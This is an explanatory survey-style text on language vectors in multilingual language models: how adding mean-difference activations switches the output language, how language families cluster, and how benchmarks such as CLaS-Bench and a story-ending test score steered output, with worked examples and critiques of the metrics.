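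They tried the pairwise shift at strength 1, without scaling the vector to length one, and they tried projecting onto the target language's subspace. Each raised the target language's share by a similar amount. Together they did better:

| | Unmodified model | Shift plus projection |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted tokens in the target language's list | 10% | 47% |
| Predicted tokens in the source language's list | 75% | 21% |

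The starting figure is 10% rather than zero because the lists overlap. About a quarter of the unmodified predictions were tokens common to nearly all languages, which count for neither language. If that share stayed the same, a little over 60% of the remaining predictions were in the target language.

These figures are averages over language pairs and over separate interventions at each layer, so they include layers where the intervention works poorly. Results varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of 11 to 25 percentage points. The experiment has no random-direction control, but a random disturbance is very unlikely to favour each of 88 languages specifically when that language is the target.

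The benefit of projection counts against the idea that languages differ only by a constant vector. Projection sets every token to the target language's mean along directions where that language barely varies, which erases any variation the source language had there. Chang and colleagues suggest that this variation may encode tokens or features specific to the source language, and that it acts as noise after a plain shift. Grammatical gender might be an example when switching from French to English. If they are right, part of what makes a token French varies between French tokens, and a constant vector can't remove it. This may be one reason the experiments on multilingual BERT needed strengths of 2 or 3 to complete a switch.

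The 47% measures language adherence, but the test does not measure whether the output preserves the content. A model that predicted "pero" (but) at every position would score as fully Spanish. The samples from multilingual BERT show how much adherence and content preservation can differ.

### Language-sensitive and language-neutral axes

An axis is language-sensitive if you can tell which language a text is in from its activation's position along that axis, and language-neutral if you can't. The line between the mean activations of two languages is an obvious candidate for a language-sensitive axis. Chang and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to find the axes that best separate all 88 languages. This method finds directions in which groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group.

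Languages clustered loosely by family along the first two of these axes. In the early layers and the last one, they clustered more by script, perhaps because those layers are close to the written input or output. The axes computed at layer 8 arranged the languages in nearly the same way for layers 5 to 9, so the model seems to keep this information mostly unchanged while it changes other things. A shift along these axes at layer 5 might therefore persist to layer 9, although the researchers did not test that.

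The same method also found axes that encode a token's position in the text. Positions formed curves, rings and spirals along these axes, and a token's position could be identified without knowing its language. This is unsurprising because XLM-R adds the same position signal to every language's tokens before the first layer, so the result mainly confirms that the method can recover language-neutral information.

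Part of speech is a harder test, because nobody labels the nouns for the model. The researchers took labels from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences that covers 61 of the 88 languages, and searched the pooled data for axes that separate parts of speech. Nouns, verbs and adjectives formed rough clusters on these axes regardless of language, and the axes separated them in layers 1 to 10. So the model encodes some grammatical information in a form that languages share. It is unclear how much more lies on axes specific to one language, because searching pooled data favours shared directions.

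The axes for language, position and part of speech were often perpendicular to one another. Language vectors depend on this, because moving along one axis then leaves the others unchanged. But it is fairly weak evidence that the features are separable, for two reasons that Chang and colleagues give themselves. A few directions in a space of several hundred dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and the features were chosen because they were unlikely to be related. The two language-neutral features, position and part of speech, also don't capture word meaning, so a sentence could keep both and still stop making sense.

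The languages share a space only after a projection removes the language-sensitive axes. In the full space, two languages' activations hardly overlap if they are well separated along even one axis, however similar they are along the others. The results also complicate the common claim that multilingual models put all languages in one shared space.

These results come from one model and 88 languages, of which 52 are Indo-European and only two are African. The researchers warn that their sample may make languages look more alike than they are. They also think some language-sensitive axes probably reflect topic differences between the web corpora.

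### Language families in newer models

If the vectors for related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, lie close together, that would suggest that a language vector is made up, at least partly, of properties that languages share to different degrees, such as vocabulary and grammar. There would be no reason to expect this grouping if the model marked each language with an arbitrary label.

Language vectors in recent decoder-only models do group by language family. *CLaS-Bench* compared vectors for 32 languages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors were highly similar within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) found family groups among 21 languages in Google's Gemma-2-9B, and a component shared by all the families.

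Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, report the cosine distances between language vectors. They used parallel sentences from FLORES-200 to compute vectors from English to 19 other languages at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then grouped the vectors step by step, starting with the closest. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so lower means closer.

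| Languages | Cosine distance | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Urdu | 0.024 | Very close relatives, different scripts |
| Catalan and Galician | 0.027 | Both Romance, same script |
| Bulgarian and Greek | 0.041 | Neighbours from different branches of Indo-European, different scripts |
| Basque and Turkish | 0.136 | Unrelated, same script |
| Japanese and Chinese | 0.146 | Unrelated, some shared characters |

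Bengali then joined Hindi and Urdu, and Spanish and French joined the Romance pair. But another group consisted of Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese, which belong to four language families. Kirtane and Huang conclude that the structure reflects a mix of relatedness, script and similarities internal to the model.

These distances depend on where the vectors start. Every vector starts from the English mean, so the cosine measures the angle between two languages as seen from English. London and Paris lie in almost the same direction from New York, but in nearly opposite directions from Dieppe, on the coast between them. Languages far from English may look close together for the same reason.

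The random vectors that Kirtane and Huang used for comparison don't rule this out, because they had no common starting point. They were all nearly perpendicular, with distances around 1, but subtracting one of them from all the others would by itself bring the distances down to about 0.5 if the vectors had equal lengths. The closest language pairs have distances far below that, and the top three pairs in the table were also the closest when the researchers computed the vectors from other data. The close pairs are therefore probably real, but the looser groups are less certain.

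A comparison that doesn't depend on English gives similar results. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, measured how much the whole activation distributions of 38 Indo-European languages overlap in 12 mostly older models. They used these measurements to build a family tree for each model and compared it with a tree that linguists had built statistically from related words. XLM-R's tree kept the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages in separate groups. Its mistakes included placing the two Baltic languages among the Slavic ones and pairing Greek with Welsh. Two other models' trees also paired Greek with Welsh.

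Script only partly explains the clusters. Slavic languages written in Cyrillic clustered separately from those written in Latin letters, but Hindi and Urdu stayed together despite their different scripts, and Persian did not move towards Arabic, whose script it shares. The researchers also found that in Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, the tree began to resemble the reference after only 100 training steps. By then a model has probably learned little beyond which tokens are common, so some of the family resemblance may come from shared letters and word pieces, although that would not explain why Hindi and Urdu stayed together.

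### Whether the distances predict behaviour

*CLaS-Bench* suggests that switching between related languages might need a smaller intervention than switching between, say, Japanese and Arabic, but it does not test this. Its steering experiments scaled every vector to length one and used the same strength for all language pairs, so the distance between the means did not affect the size of the intervention.

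Kirtane and Huang tested whether nearby vectors are interchangeable, although they measured correct answers rather than the output language. They gave Llama a few worked maths problems in English, followed by a question in one of 12 other languages, and added a language vector to the prompt's activations. Then they replaced that vector with the nearest language's vector, the farthest language's vector or a random one, keeping the length the same.

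| Vector added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| The question's own language | 65.87% |
| Nearest language | 63.59% |
| Random direction | 62.43% |
| Farthest language | 62.10% |

The scores fall in the order one would expect if distance mattered, but the gap between nearest and farthest is only 1.5 points. Judging by the scores, each language had 84 questions, so the gap is about 15 questions out of roughly 1,000. The nearest vector scored higher in five languages, the farthest scored higher in three, and the two tied in four. German and Swahili account for most of the gap, and Swahili's "nearest" language was Catalan, which is unrelated to it.

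Catalan and Galician are the best case for interchangeable vectors, but the substitution works in only one direction. Catalan's vector raised accuracy on Galician questions from 64.29% to 71.43%, three quarters of the gain from Galician's own vector. Galician's vector did not raise accuracy on Catalan questions. The stronger result is that for eight languages, the language's own vector was the best of all 12 or tied for best. Llama's language vectors evidently carry something specific to each language, but cosine distance is at most a rough guide to which vectors can replace others.

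Geometry may be more useful for choosing which layers to intervene in. Before running any steering experiments, *Multilingual Steering by Design* used correlations between language vectors to predict which layers would work well for switching languages. The predicted layers were among the best in both models tested.

Rakshit and colleagues found that models with more accurate family trees tended to score higher on a multilingual test of natural-language inference. The rank correlation was about 0.8 for two measures of the tree's overall structure, but 0.38, which is not statistically significant, for a stricter measure of exact local groupings. Even the higher figures are uncertain because they come from only eight models. Training data could also explain them. Multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa had better trees than the mainly English originals, and a model trained on more languages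 should do better on a multilingual test however its activations are arranged.

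## Answering open questions in a chosen language

Multilingual BERT's word-by-word output was easy to check but hardly usable as text. A decoder-only model can write fluent paragraphs after the same kind of shift, but a question such as "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" has many acceptable answers, so researchers can't score the output just by comparing it with a reference. They need to measure separately whether the output is in the target language and whether it still answers the question.

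### Adding a topic and a language together

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used language vectors to test whether models choose topic words in English and then translate them. They gave four models the beginning of a sentence in English, Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. They then added a language vector for the desired output language and a topic vector meant to bring up a particular word, such as "animal".

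Each vector was the difference between the model's activations on two sets of sentences. The researchers had ten sentences per language for each of 72 words. For a topic vector, they compared the sentences for one word with those for its opposite ("good" with "bad"), or with a general set if the word had no natural opposite. For the Dutch language vector, they compared Dutch sentences with English ones. They used five held-out words to choose the strengths, 10 for the language vector and 5 for the topic vector. They do not mention scaling the vectors to length one, but without scaling, a strength of 10 would move the activations ten times the distance between the two languages.

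An attempt counted as a success if the sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into stuttering. Attempts succeeded at 20–40% of layers on average, and the reported results come from the best layers. Topic vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that the models make decisions about meaning in a space close to English.

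The experiment is a weak test of language switching. The prompt was already in the desired output language, so the model might well have continued in that language without the vector. The success criterion also did not include a language identifier. The target word gives some indication of the language, but 14 of the target words, including "water" and "bank", are spelled the same in English and Dutch.

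Under the additive assumption, the topic vector for "animal" would be the same in every language. Schut and colleagues found that topic vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages. That is high, but the topic direction may still depend partly on the language. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since the sample was only ten sentences per word. However, adding the language vector brought the topic vectors closer together, which suggests that part of the difference is systematic.

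### Finnish answers to English questions

Leino and Karlgren, in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors* (2025), tested switching the output language of Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on English and Finnish. They asked it 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Their vector was the average difference between the activations for 997 Finnish sentences and those for their English translations, not scaled to length one. They added it after every layer and then rescaled each activation to its original length. The best strength was only 0.15, but the small shifts accumulate from layer to layer.

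Another model, Mistral Large 2, rated each answer from 1 to 4 for Finnish fluency and for correctness.

| Setup | Finnish fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| English questions, no steering | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| Finnish questions, no steering | 3.89 | 2.79 |
| English questions, language vector | 3.67 | 2.47 |
| English questions, instruction to answer in Finnish | 3.06 | 2.66 |

The vector produced much better Finnish than the instruction did, but the answers were less correct. The unmodified model did equally well on Finnish and English questions, so Finnish itself does not explain the difference. Leino and Karlgren suggest that the vector captures other attributes along with the language.

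Most of the answers were entirely in Finnish, but some contained an English word. Asked what ugly ducklings become when they grow up, the model began "Ugly ankanpoikaset", with only the second word in Finnish. All of these English words came from the question. A decoder-only model can copy earlier tokens, which may make words in the prompt harder to switch to Finnish than other words. Multilingual BERT had a similar bias towards the English words in its input.

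The researchers also computed a vector from a single pair of translated sentences about printers. It produced fairly fluent Finnish, but the answer to "Why do veins appear blue?" was about the ink in inkjet printers. Under the additive assumption, the shared topic should have cancelled out. Evidently the model's activations for a topic differ somewhat between Finnish and English, and the vector includes that difference. With more pairs on varied topics, these differences average out and correctness recovers.

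### Seventy questions in 32 languages

*CLaS-Bench* extends this kind of test to every combination of question language and target language among 32 languages. Its 70 questions range from the basics of quantum computing to how a medieval knight would introduce himself at a royal banquet. The researchers translated them with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each target language, a model is asked all 70 questions in each of the 32 languages, which gives 2,240 answers per target and 71,680 in total.

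The researchers ran the benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. For Llama, they used the same vectors and settings as in the Russian example. For Aya, they computed the vectors the same way but added them at layer 4 with a strength of 10.

The language identifier FastText determines the language of each answer, and language adherence is the share of answers in the target language. For 70 of the 2,240 questions, the source and target languages are the same, so a method that does nothing should still reach about 3% adherence.

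Relevance measures content preservation. A small model, Qwen-3-8B, scores each answer 0 if it is unrelated or gibberish, 1 if it is partly relevant, and 2 if it is clearly relevant and coherent. The model is instructed to ignore the answer's language. Relevance is the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × adherence × relevance / (adherence + relevance)

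Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. When the target was Danish, one of the weaker methods, which steers along principal components, had 85.5% adherence but only 9.7% relevance, so its output was mostly in Danish but rarely useful. The ordinary average of the two scores is 47.6, while the harmonic mean is 2 × 85.5 × 9.7 / 95.2, or 17.4.

### Results on Llama

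The researchers compared the language vector with adding an instruction to the question, either in English, such as "Respond in German", or in the target language. They also tried adjusting language neurons, which are numbers inside the layers that are active mainly for one language, and taking the mean difference between sparse autoencoder features. The remaining methods add a direction to the residual stream, as the language vector does, but use a different way of choosing it.

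| Method | Adherence | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language vector (difference between means) | 83.5% | 85.5% | 84.5 |
| Language neurons | 80.2% | 80.0% | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8% | 88.5% | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5% | 90.4% | 67.3 |
| Classifier direction (linear probe) | 34.0% | 85.2% | 48.6 |
| Difference between sparse autoencoder features | 29.5% | 74.3% | 42.3 |
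| Linear discriminant | 13.9% | 79.3% | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6% | 8.9% | 15.1 |

The language vector scored above 90 for 19 of the 32 target languages. The neuron method scored higher than the language vector for eight languages, including English, German and Hindi, but its results were less consistent across languages, and it scored only 53.7 for Danish.

The vector outperforms the instructions only in adherence. In one example, the model was given the question about stress in Spanish and had to answer in German. It answered in Spanish with either instruction, but with the vector it wrote good tips in German after a slightly odd opening, "Es ist wichtig, dass es verschiedene Strategien gibt" (it is important that there are various strategies).

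The judge ignores language, so an answer in the wrong language can still count as relevant. The averages limit how much such answers can raise the relevance score. With the vector, 16.5% of answers were in the wrong language. Even if all of these got full marks, they would contribute only 16.5 of the 85.5 points of relevance, leaving at least 69 from answers in the target language. With the English instruction, only 54.8% of answers were in the target language, so they could contribute at most 54.8 points. On Llama, then, answers in the target language contributed more relevance points with the vector than with the English instruction, however the judge's marks were distributed.

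Using the vector probably does lose some content, though. An instruction in Thai gave 80.6% adherence and 92.3% relevance. Even if every answer that failed to switch scored 100% for relevance, the Thai answers would average at least 90%. The Thai answers produced with the vector average at most 85%. The comparison isn't perfect, because the instruction may have worked mainly on easier questions, but Leino and Karlgren's results also show a modest loss.

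### Why better classifiers make worse vectors

The linear probes identified a text's language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but steering with their directions scored only 48.6. The researchers suggest that methods trained on language labels overfit to peculiarities of the training data. Another, simpler reason is that the best direction for telling two languages apart can be a poor one for switching output from one to the other.

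Suppose the average activations for two languages differ by (4, 1). Within each language, the first number has a variance of 16 and the second has a variance of 0.25. The linear discriminant divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.25, 4). This suits a classifier, because the second number distinguishes the languages more reliably. But shifting an activation in that direction by the length of the original difference would close only about 6% of the gap in the first number and move the second about four times as far as needed, so the later layers would receive an activation that resembles neither language.

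The probe and the discriminant also contrast the target language with many others at once, while the language vector subtracts only the source language. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using a classifier.

Principal components fail for a different reason. Before looking for the main directions of variation, the researchers subtract the language's mean, which is what a language vector uses. The directions that remain are those along which texts in the same language differ from each other. Steering along them mostly amplifies content that is already there, which may explain why one Korean answer kept repeating the same words about "improving the method".

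The low score for sparse autoencoders is less certain. Ready-made autoencoders were available for only five layers of Llama. The researchers write that a strength of 15 worked best, but they list 5 as the setting for the main results.

### Prompting wins on Aya

Aya reverses the ranking of vectors and instructions.

| Method | Adherence | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 94.7% | 87.5% | 90.2 |
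| Instruction in the target language | 90.6% | 92.4% | 88.9 |
| Language neurons | 91.3% | 82.1% | 84.2 |
| Language vector | 80.7% | 92.1% | 83.1 |
| Classifier direction (linear probe) | 8.6% | 93.8% | 15.0 |
| Linear discriminant | 7.0% | 94.3% | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 3.7% | 94.3% | 7.1 |

The Aya scores are averages of the scores for each of the 32 languages, whereas the Llama scores combine the overall averages of adherence and relevance. Calculated the same way as Aya's, Llama's scores are 81.9 with the vector and 63.7 with the English instruction. So the vector worked about equally well on both models, while the instruction worked far better on Aya. The vector leads on Llama mostly because Llama often fails to follow an instruction to change language.

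The language vector was better than all the other methods only in the Llama averages, although the researchers describe it as consistently better. On Aya, the vector beat the instructions for just two target languages, English and Tibetan, and for Tibetan every method scored below 17. Aya's answers in the target language were also more relevant with the English instruction, scoring at least 82.2 points, than with the vector, where they scored at most 80.7.

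With the language vector, Aya's answers scored 92.1% for relevance, only about two points below the 94.3% scored with the principal components and the discriminant. Those two methods barely changed the output language, so their score is a fair estimate of Aya's relevance without any intervention.

Comparisons on other tasks also suggest that vectors help most where models ignore the instruction. *LangFIR* (2026) tested questions about an English passage that had to be answered in one of five other languages. The prompted model almost always answered in English and scored 10.8 for word overlap with the reference answers, while the steering methods scored between 11.0 and 19.4. Prompting was better than steering for translating sentences. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (2026) found the same pattern with sparse autoencoder features, although prompting's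 lead in translation was small. In question answering, combining the instruction with steering gave the best language control and the best answers. *CLaS-Bench* did not test that combination, which would have been useful because the two methods have different weaknesses.

### Languages the vector does not reach

On Llama, the English instruction outscored the vector for six target languages.

| Target | Instruction: adherence, relevance | Vector: adherence, relevance | Scores: instruction, vector |
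|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 64.6%, 22.6% | 4.5%, 79.1% | 33.5, 8.5 |
| Georgian | 91.9%, 71.2% | 21.3%, 71.9% | 80.3, 32.9 |
| Kazakh | 75.2%, 55.3% | 32.3%, 60.7% | 63.7, 42.1 |
| Maltese | 94.8%, 53.8% | 8.7%, 72.9% | 68.7, 15.6 |
| Swahili | 95.8%, 74.5% | 51.7%, 48.0% | 83.8, 49.8 |
| Slovak | 75.9%, 92.8% | 77.9%, 77.5% | 83.5, 77.7 |

Georgian is the clearest example of a language that Llama can write but rarely does when the vector is added. When asked to answer in Georgian, it did so 92% of the time, and most of those answers were relevant. Maltese is similar, although the answers were worse. The prompted answers for Tibetan, however, were mostly irrelevant or incoherent, so the model may be unable to write much useful Tibetan. The vector's 79.1% relevance for Tibetan comes almost entirely from answers in another language.

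For Swahili, the vector's adherence and relevance add up to slightly less than 100%, so it could have scored 49.8 without producing a single answer that was both in Swahili and relevant. Some answers surely were both, but the score doesn't measure how many.

Apart from Slovak, these are languages with relatively little training text available. The pattern is clearer with Aya. Schut and colleagues list 23 training languages for its predecessor, Aya-23, and 22 of them are in the benchmark. The vector's adherence was above 90% for all 22. Among the other ten languages, it was above 90% only for Swedish. It was 45.9% for Thai, 34.1% for Swahili and 19.1% for Georgian, while the English instruction achieved over 98% for all three.

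Steering with the vector therefore seems to require more training in a language than instructing the model does. One possible reason is that the means come from text the model reads, not text it writes. A model with little training in Georgian may process Georgian input as unfamiliar fragments, and the average of those activations may bear little resemblance to its activations when it writes Georgian. Another possibility is that the Georgian mean is unusually far from the others, so the shift, which has the same length for every language, is too small. Raising the strength for these languages alone would test the second explanation.

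### How far to trust the scores

The oddest result is for English. With the instruction, Llama scored 7.1 and its adherence was 3.7%, or about 83 of 2,240 answers. Seventy of the questions were already in English, so "Respond in English" apparently had almost no effect on the rest. Llama followed "Respond in Swahili" 95.8% of the time, and Aya's adherence for English was 89.1%. The researchers take the failure as a sign that models ignore or misinterpret explicit instructions. A fault in the setup, such as an instruction that never reached the model, seems at least as likely. Llama's Russian answer to the question about critical thinking is one of these English-target cases, so it may not be a typical failure of prompting.

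If English is left out of the averages, the vector still leads the English instruction on Llama by about 15 points, down from 16.8.

The choice of settings also favours the vector. The researchers chose its layer and strength by comparing benchmark scores, and they don't describe using a separate set of questions for this. They used one setting for all 32 languages, which left little room to overfit, but the instructions weren't tuned in a comparable way. Each had a single wording, and wording can matter a great deal, as it did for Gonen and colleagues' translation templates. Choosing the better of the two instructions for each language would raise the average of Llama's language scores from 63.7 to 69.9, still well short of the vector's 81.9. A more forceful instruction might narrow the gap further.

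One model with 8 billion parameters rated the answers' relevance, and the researchers report no check of its ratings against human judgement. Its ratings may be unreliable in languages it handles poorly, which could partly explain the low relevance scores for the Tibetan and Maltese answers. Leino and Karlgren did compare their judge with three human raters and found good agreement, though on only ten answers.

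The language identifier also has limits. On Aya, four methods all score 13.8% adherence for Kazakh, including two that hardly change the output for most other languages. A method with no effect should score about 3%, so the identifier may be mistaking other text for Kazakh, or the table may contain an error.

A single label per answer also can't show that an answer mixes languages. One of Aya's steered answers, which the researchers count as successful Slovak, is a concert review that contains the Czech phrase "hudební zážitek" (musical experience) instead of the Slovak "hudobný zážitok". Adherence and relevance don't measure grammatical correctness, so text like this can get full marks on both.

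## Story endings scored for language, grammar and sense

*CLaS-Bench* scores language and relevance separately and doesn't test grammar. Michaelov and colleagues test each output for language, grammar and meaning, and count it as a success only if it passes all three. In their experiment, a model reads a story in one language and writes the final sentence in another. The prompt doesn't ask for a switch, so only the steering can cause it.

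The stories come from XStoryCloze, a translation of the StoryCloze benchmark. Each story has one plausible and one implausible ending, and the usual task is to give the plausible one a higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues instead have the model write its own ending, and compare it with the benchmark's two endings in the target language.

Suppose an English story is about Maria, who practises a piano piece every day for a month before a recital. The two Spanish endings might be "María tocó la pieza sin errores" (Maria played the piece without mistakes) and "María nunca había visto un piano" (Maria had never seen a piano). A steered model should write a Spanish sentence that resembles the first more than the second.

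### Three tests on one sentence

The language test uses a fastText identifier from the translation project No Language Left Behind. An ending passes if the identifier ranks the target language above all others.

The grammar test uses an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, based on how often such sequences occur in a large corpus. Garbled text has a high perplexity under such a model. To set a limit, the researchers use text from an unsteered model that works entirely in the target language. A steered ending passes if

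log-perplexity ≤ mean + 2 × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the unsteered text. If unsteered Spanish endings averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, a steered ending could score up to 7.

A neural language model would measure grammar more sensitively, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that such models often generate repetitive text. A model with this tendency would assign high probability to repetitive text and so give it a good score.

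For the meaning test, the researchers use LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in many languages into vectors and places translations close together. An ending passes if its vector has a higher cosine similarity to the plausible ending than to the implausible one.

Here is how four endings to Maria's story would probably fare with Spanish as the target:

| Ending | Language | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
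| "Maria played beautifully." | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "María pieza la tocó de sin el errores." | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "María no sabía qué era un piano." (Maria did not know what a piano was.) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "María tocó muy bien." (Maria played very well.) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The English ending passes the meaning test because LaBSE compares sentences across languages, so a method that did nothing could get a good score for meaning. That ending still fails the grammar test, since English word sequences are rare in the Spanish corpus used to train the n-gram model.

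Michaelov and colleagues call the share of endings that pass all three tests "adhered coherence". It can't be calculated from the pass rates for the individual tests. If 60% of endings passed each test, the share passing all three could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) used a simpler rule of this kind. It scored each steered output by its LaBSE similarity to the original English prompt, and gave outputs in the wrong language zero. This also prevents a method from scoring well without switching languages, but it doesn't test grammar, and a model that merely translated the question would score higher than one that answered it.

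The grammar test is fairly lenient. If the log-perplexities of unsteered text follow a bell curve, about 98% of that text would pass. The test sets only an upper limit on perplexity, so a stock phrase always passes, and a common phrase repeated several times might too. An n-gram model scores only a few words at a time, so it can miss a verb that disagrees with a distant subject. Each model's limit probably comes from its own unsteered text, which would make the Hindi test easier for a model that normally writes poor Hindi.

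### How much the meaning test measures

Michaelov and colleagues give no chance level for the meaning test, but it should be about 50%, because a sentence unrelated to the story is about as likely to be closer to one ending as to the other.

The true chance level could be somewhat higher or lower. If plausible endings tend to be happier than implausible ones, for example, a model that always wrote cheerful sentences would pass more than half the time while ignoring the story. Shuffling the generated endings between stories and rerunning the test would be a simple way to measure the chance level.

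Staying on topic doesn't help much either, because both endings usually concern the same people and events. *GSLM2* (2026) uses two versions of StoryCloze. One takes its wrong endings from other stories, so it mainly tests whether a model recognises an ending that fits the story's topic. The other keeps the original wrong endings, which people wrote for each story. Michaelov and colleagues use the original wrong endings, so a Spanish sentence about Maria and her piano could easily be closer to the wrong ending.

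A model that can no longer follow the story could therefore score near 50% whether or not it has kept the topic. A score clearly above 50% is better evidence, since it requires some information about how the story should end. If the chance level were exactly 50%, luck alone would rarely push the score on 1,512 stories above about 53%.

The test can also reject good endings. "Maria was so nervous that she forgot she had ever seen a piano" is a reasonable way to end the story, but it shares more with the implausible ending than with the plausible one. Two sentences can't represent every sensible ending, so a skilled human writer would probably score below 100%.

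Because of these limits, the joint score can rank a method that ignores the story above one that uses it. If the first method always produced well-formed Spanish, it would pass the language and grammar tests every time and the meaning test half the time, for a joint score of 50%. If the second switched only 60% of endings to Spanish, but got the meaning right by this test in 80% of those, it would score 48%.

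So the joint score mostly measures how reliably a method switches into well-formed text. A better measure of content preservation would be the pass rate on the meaning test among endings that pass the other two. In the imaginary comparison, that rate would be 50% for the first method and 80% for the second.

### The smallest push that satisfies a classifier

Michaelov and colleagues tested both the ordinary language vector and an adaptation of Linear Semantic Control, which Cheng and Amo Alonso introduced in *LiSeCo* (2024). The method uses a linear classifier to estimate a text's language from an activation. At each layer, it makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the estimate into a chosen range.

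For two languages, the classifier has the form

p = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length, which the classifier learns from examples. The product w·x is the sum of each number in the activation multiplied by its weight. The function σ turns this sum into p, the estimated probability that the text is in the target language. A sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and larger sums give probabilities closer to 1.

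Suppose we want to raise the probability to p\*. We need a push θ such that σ(w·(x + θ)) = p\*. The inverse of σ is the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so applying it to both sides gives

w·θ = logit(p\*) − w·x

Many different pushes satisfy this equation. Each one consists of a part that lies along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds nothing to w·θ and only makes the push longer, so the shortest push lies entirely along w. Writing it as θ = kw and solving for k gives

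θ = (logit(p\*) − w·x) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the activation already has a probability of p\* or more, the method leaves it alone.

Take w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and an activation x = (1, −2). Then w·x = 3 − 8 = −5, and the classifier gives the target language a probability of about 0.7%. To raise this to 90%, w·x must reach ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. The gap is 7.20, so the push is 7.20/25 times (3, 4), or about (0.86, 1.15). Its length is 7.20/5, or about 1.44.

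Cheng and Amo Alonso's formula has the same sign as this one. Michaelov and colleagues print the logarithm as log(1/α − 1), where α is the desired probability. This is the logit with its sign reversed, so the formula as printed would move the activation in the example to a probability of 10% instead of 90%. The reversed sign is presumably a misprint, since the method switched many models to the target language.

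### A push that depends on the activation

The ordinary language vector, which Michaelov and colleagues call the "difference in means", is the same for every activation. LiSeCo always pushes in the same direction at a given layer too, but the length of the push varies. With the weights from the example and a desired probability of 90%, the lengths are as follows:

| Starting value of w·x | Probability before the push | Length of the push |
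|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.44 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 |

The difference between LiSeCo and a fixed vector matters more as the text gets longer. Once a model has written several words of Spanish, the classifier may already classify its activations as Spanish, in which case LiSeCo stops shifting them, while a fixed vector keeps adding the full shift. In multilingual BERT, high strengths turned French sentences into commas, and an adaptive shift might avoid that kind of overshoot.

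It also makes intervening at many layers easier. The residual stream carries a shift forward, so adding the full difference between means at ten layers in a row could move an activation several times farther than intended. LiSeCo checks the activation again at every layer and adds only the shift still needed.

Michaelov and colleagues also argue that the smallest push into the target language's region should preserve meaning. They reason that a sentence's activation is closer to its translation's than to that of an unrelated sentence in the target language, so the nearest point in that region has the same content.

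This doesn't quite follow, because the nearest point in the region may not be the activation of any real sentence. In the earlier example with two numbers per token, a classifier would probably place the boundary between English and French where the first number is 0. The smallest push that reaches the boundary moves "dog" from (2, 5) to (0, 5), only halfway to "chien" at (−2, 5).

The best-performing settings fit this objection. Michaelov and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and most models did best with the strictest, which required the classifier to give the target language a probability of at least 0.99999999. In the example with w = (3, 4), reaching the 50% boundary takes a push of length 1, while reaching this threshold takes one of length 4.68. A "smallest push" can therefore go far past the boundary. This may not be excessive, since a classifier that separates two languages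 very well might give ordinary Spanish text a probability that high. But the method's success is not evidence that a barely sufficient push is best.

These results also appear to conflict with *CLaS-Bench*, where classifier directions switched languages much less reliably than the difference between means. This may be partly because *CLaS-Bench* added a fixed amount at a single layer. LiSeCo also did substantially worse than the mean difference when Michaelov and colleagues restricted it to one layer. A classifier direction may be a poor language vector at any one layer but work when interventions at several layers can make up for each other's errors.

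### Models, languages and settings

Michaelov and colleagues began with Llama 3.2 1B, which was small enough for them to test many settings. They used all six ordered pairs of English, Spanish and Hindi. Both main methods used activations at the last word of each sentence in the same set of 997 parallel sentences from FLORES. LiSeCo trained its classifiers on these activations, and the mean-difference method averaged them for each language.

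Parallel sentences have the same content in both languages, but their last words can differ in grammar. Hindi sentences normally end with a verb, while English ones often end with a noun. The difference between the Hindi and English mean activations may therefore include some of the difference between verbs and nouns, and a classifier could use that difference too. Averaging over all the words, as Sterz and colleagues do, would reduce this problem.

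A third method was a version of Turner and colleagues' activation addition that used a single pair of words. The researchers took the activation for each language's name, written in that language, and subtracted one from the other. For English to Hindi, the words were "English" and "हिन्दी". If an activation is roughly content plus language, this difference contains both the change of language and the difference between the concepts of English and Hindi.

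Activation addition's one-word vector did substantially worse on average than the mean difference at one layer or LiSeCo at many layers. This supports averaging over many sentences. However, the averages include bad settings as well as good ones, and activation addition was very sensitive to its settings, so its average may understate how well it works when carefully tuned.

The mean difference worked best with a strength of 1, without scaling the vector to length one. Multilingual BERT needed strengths of 2 or 3, probably in part because its input included each word it was predicting, whereas Llama has to generate new words.

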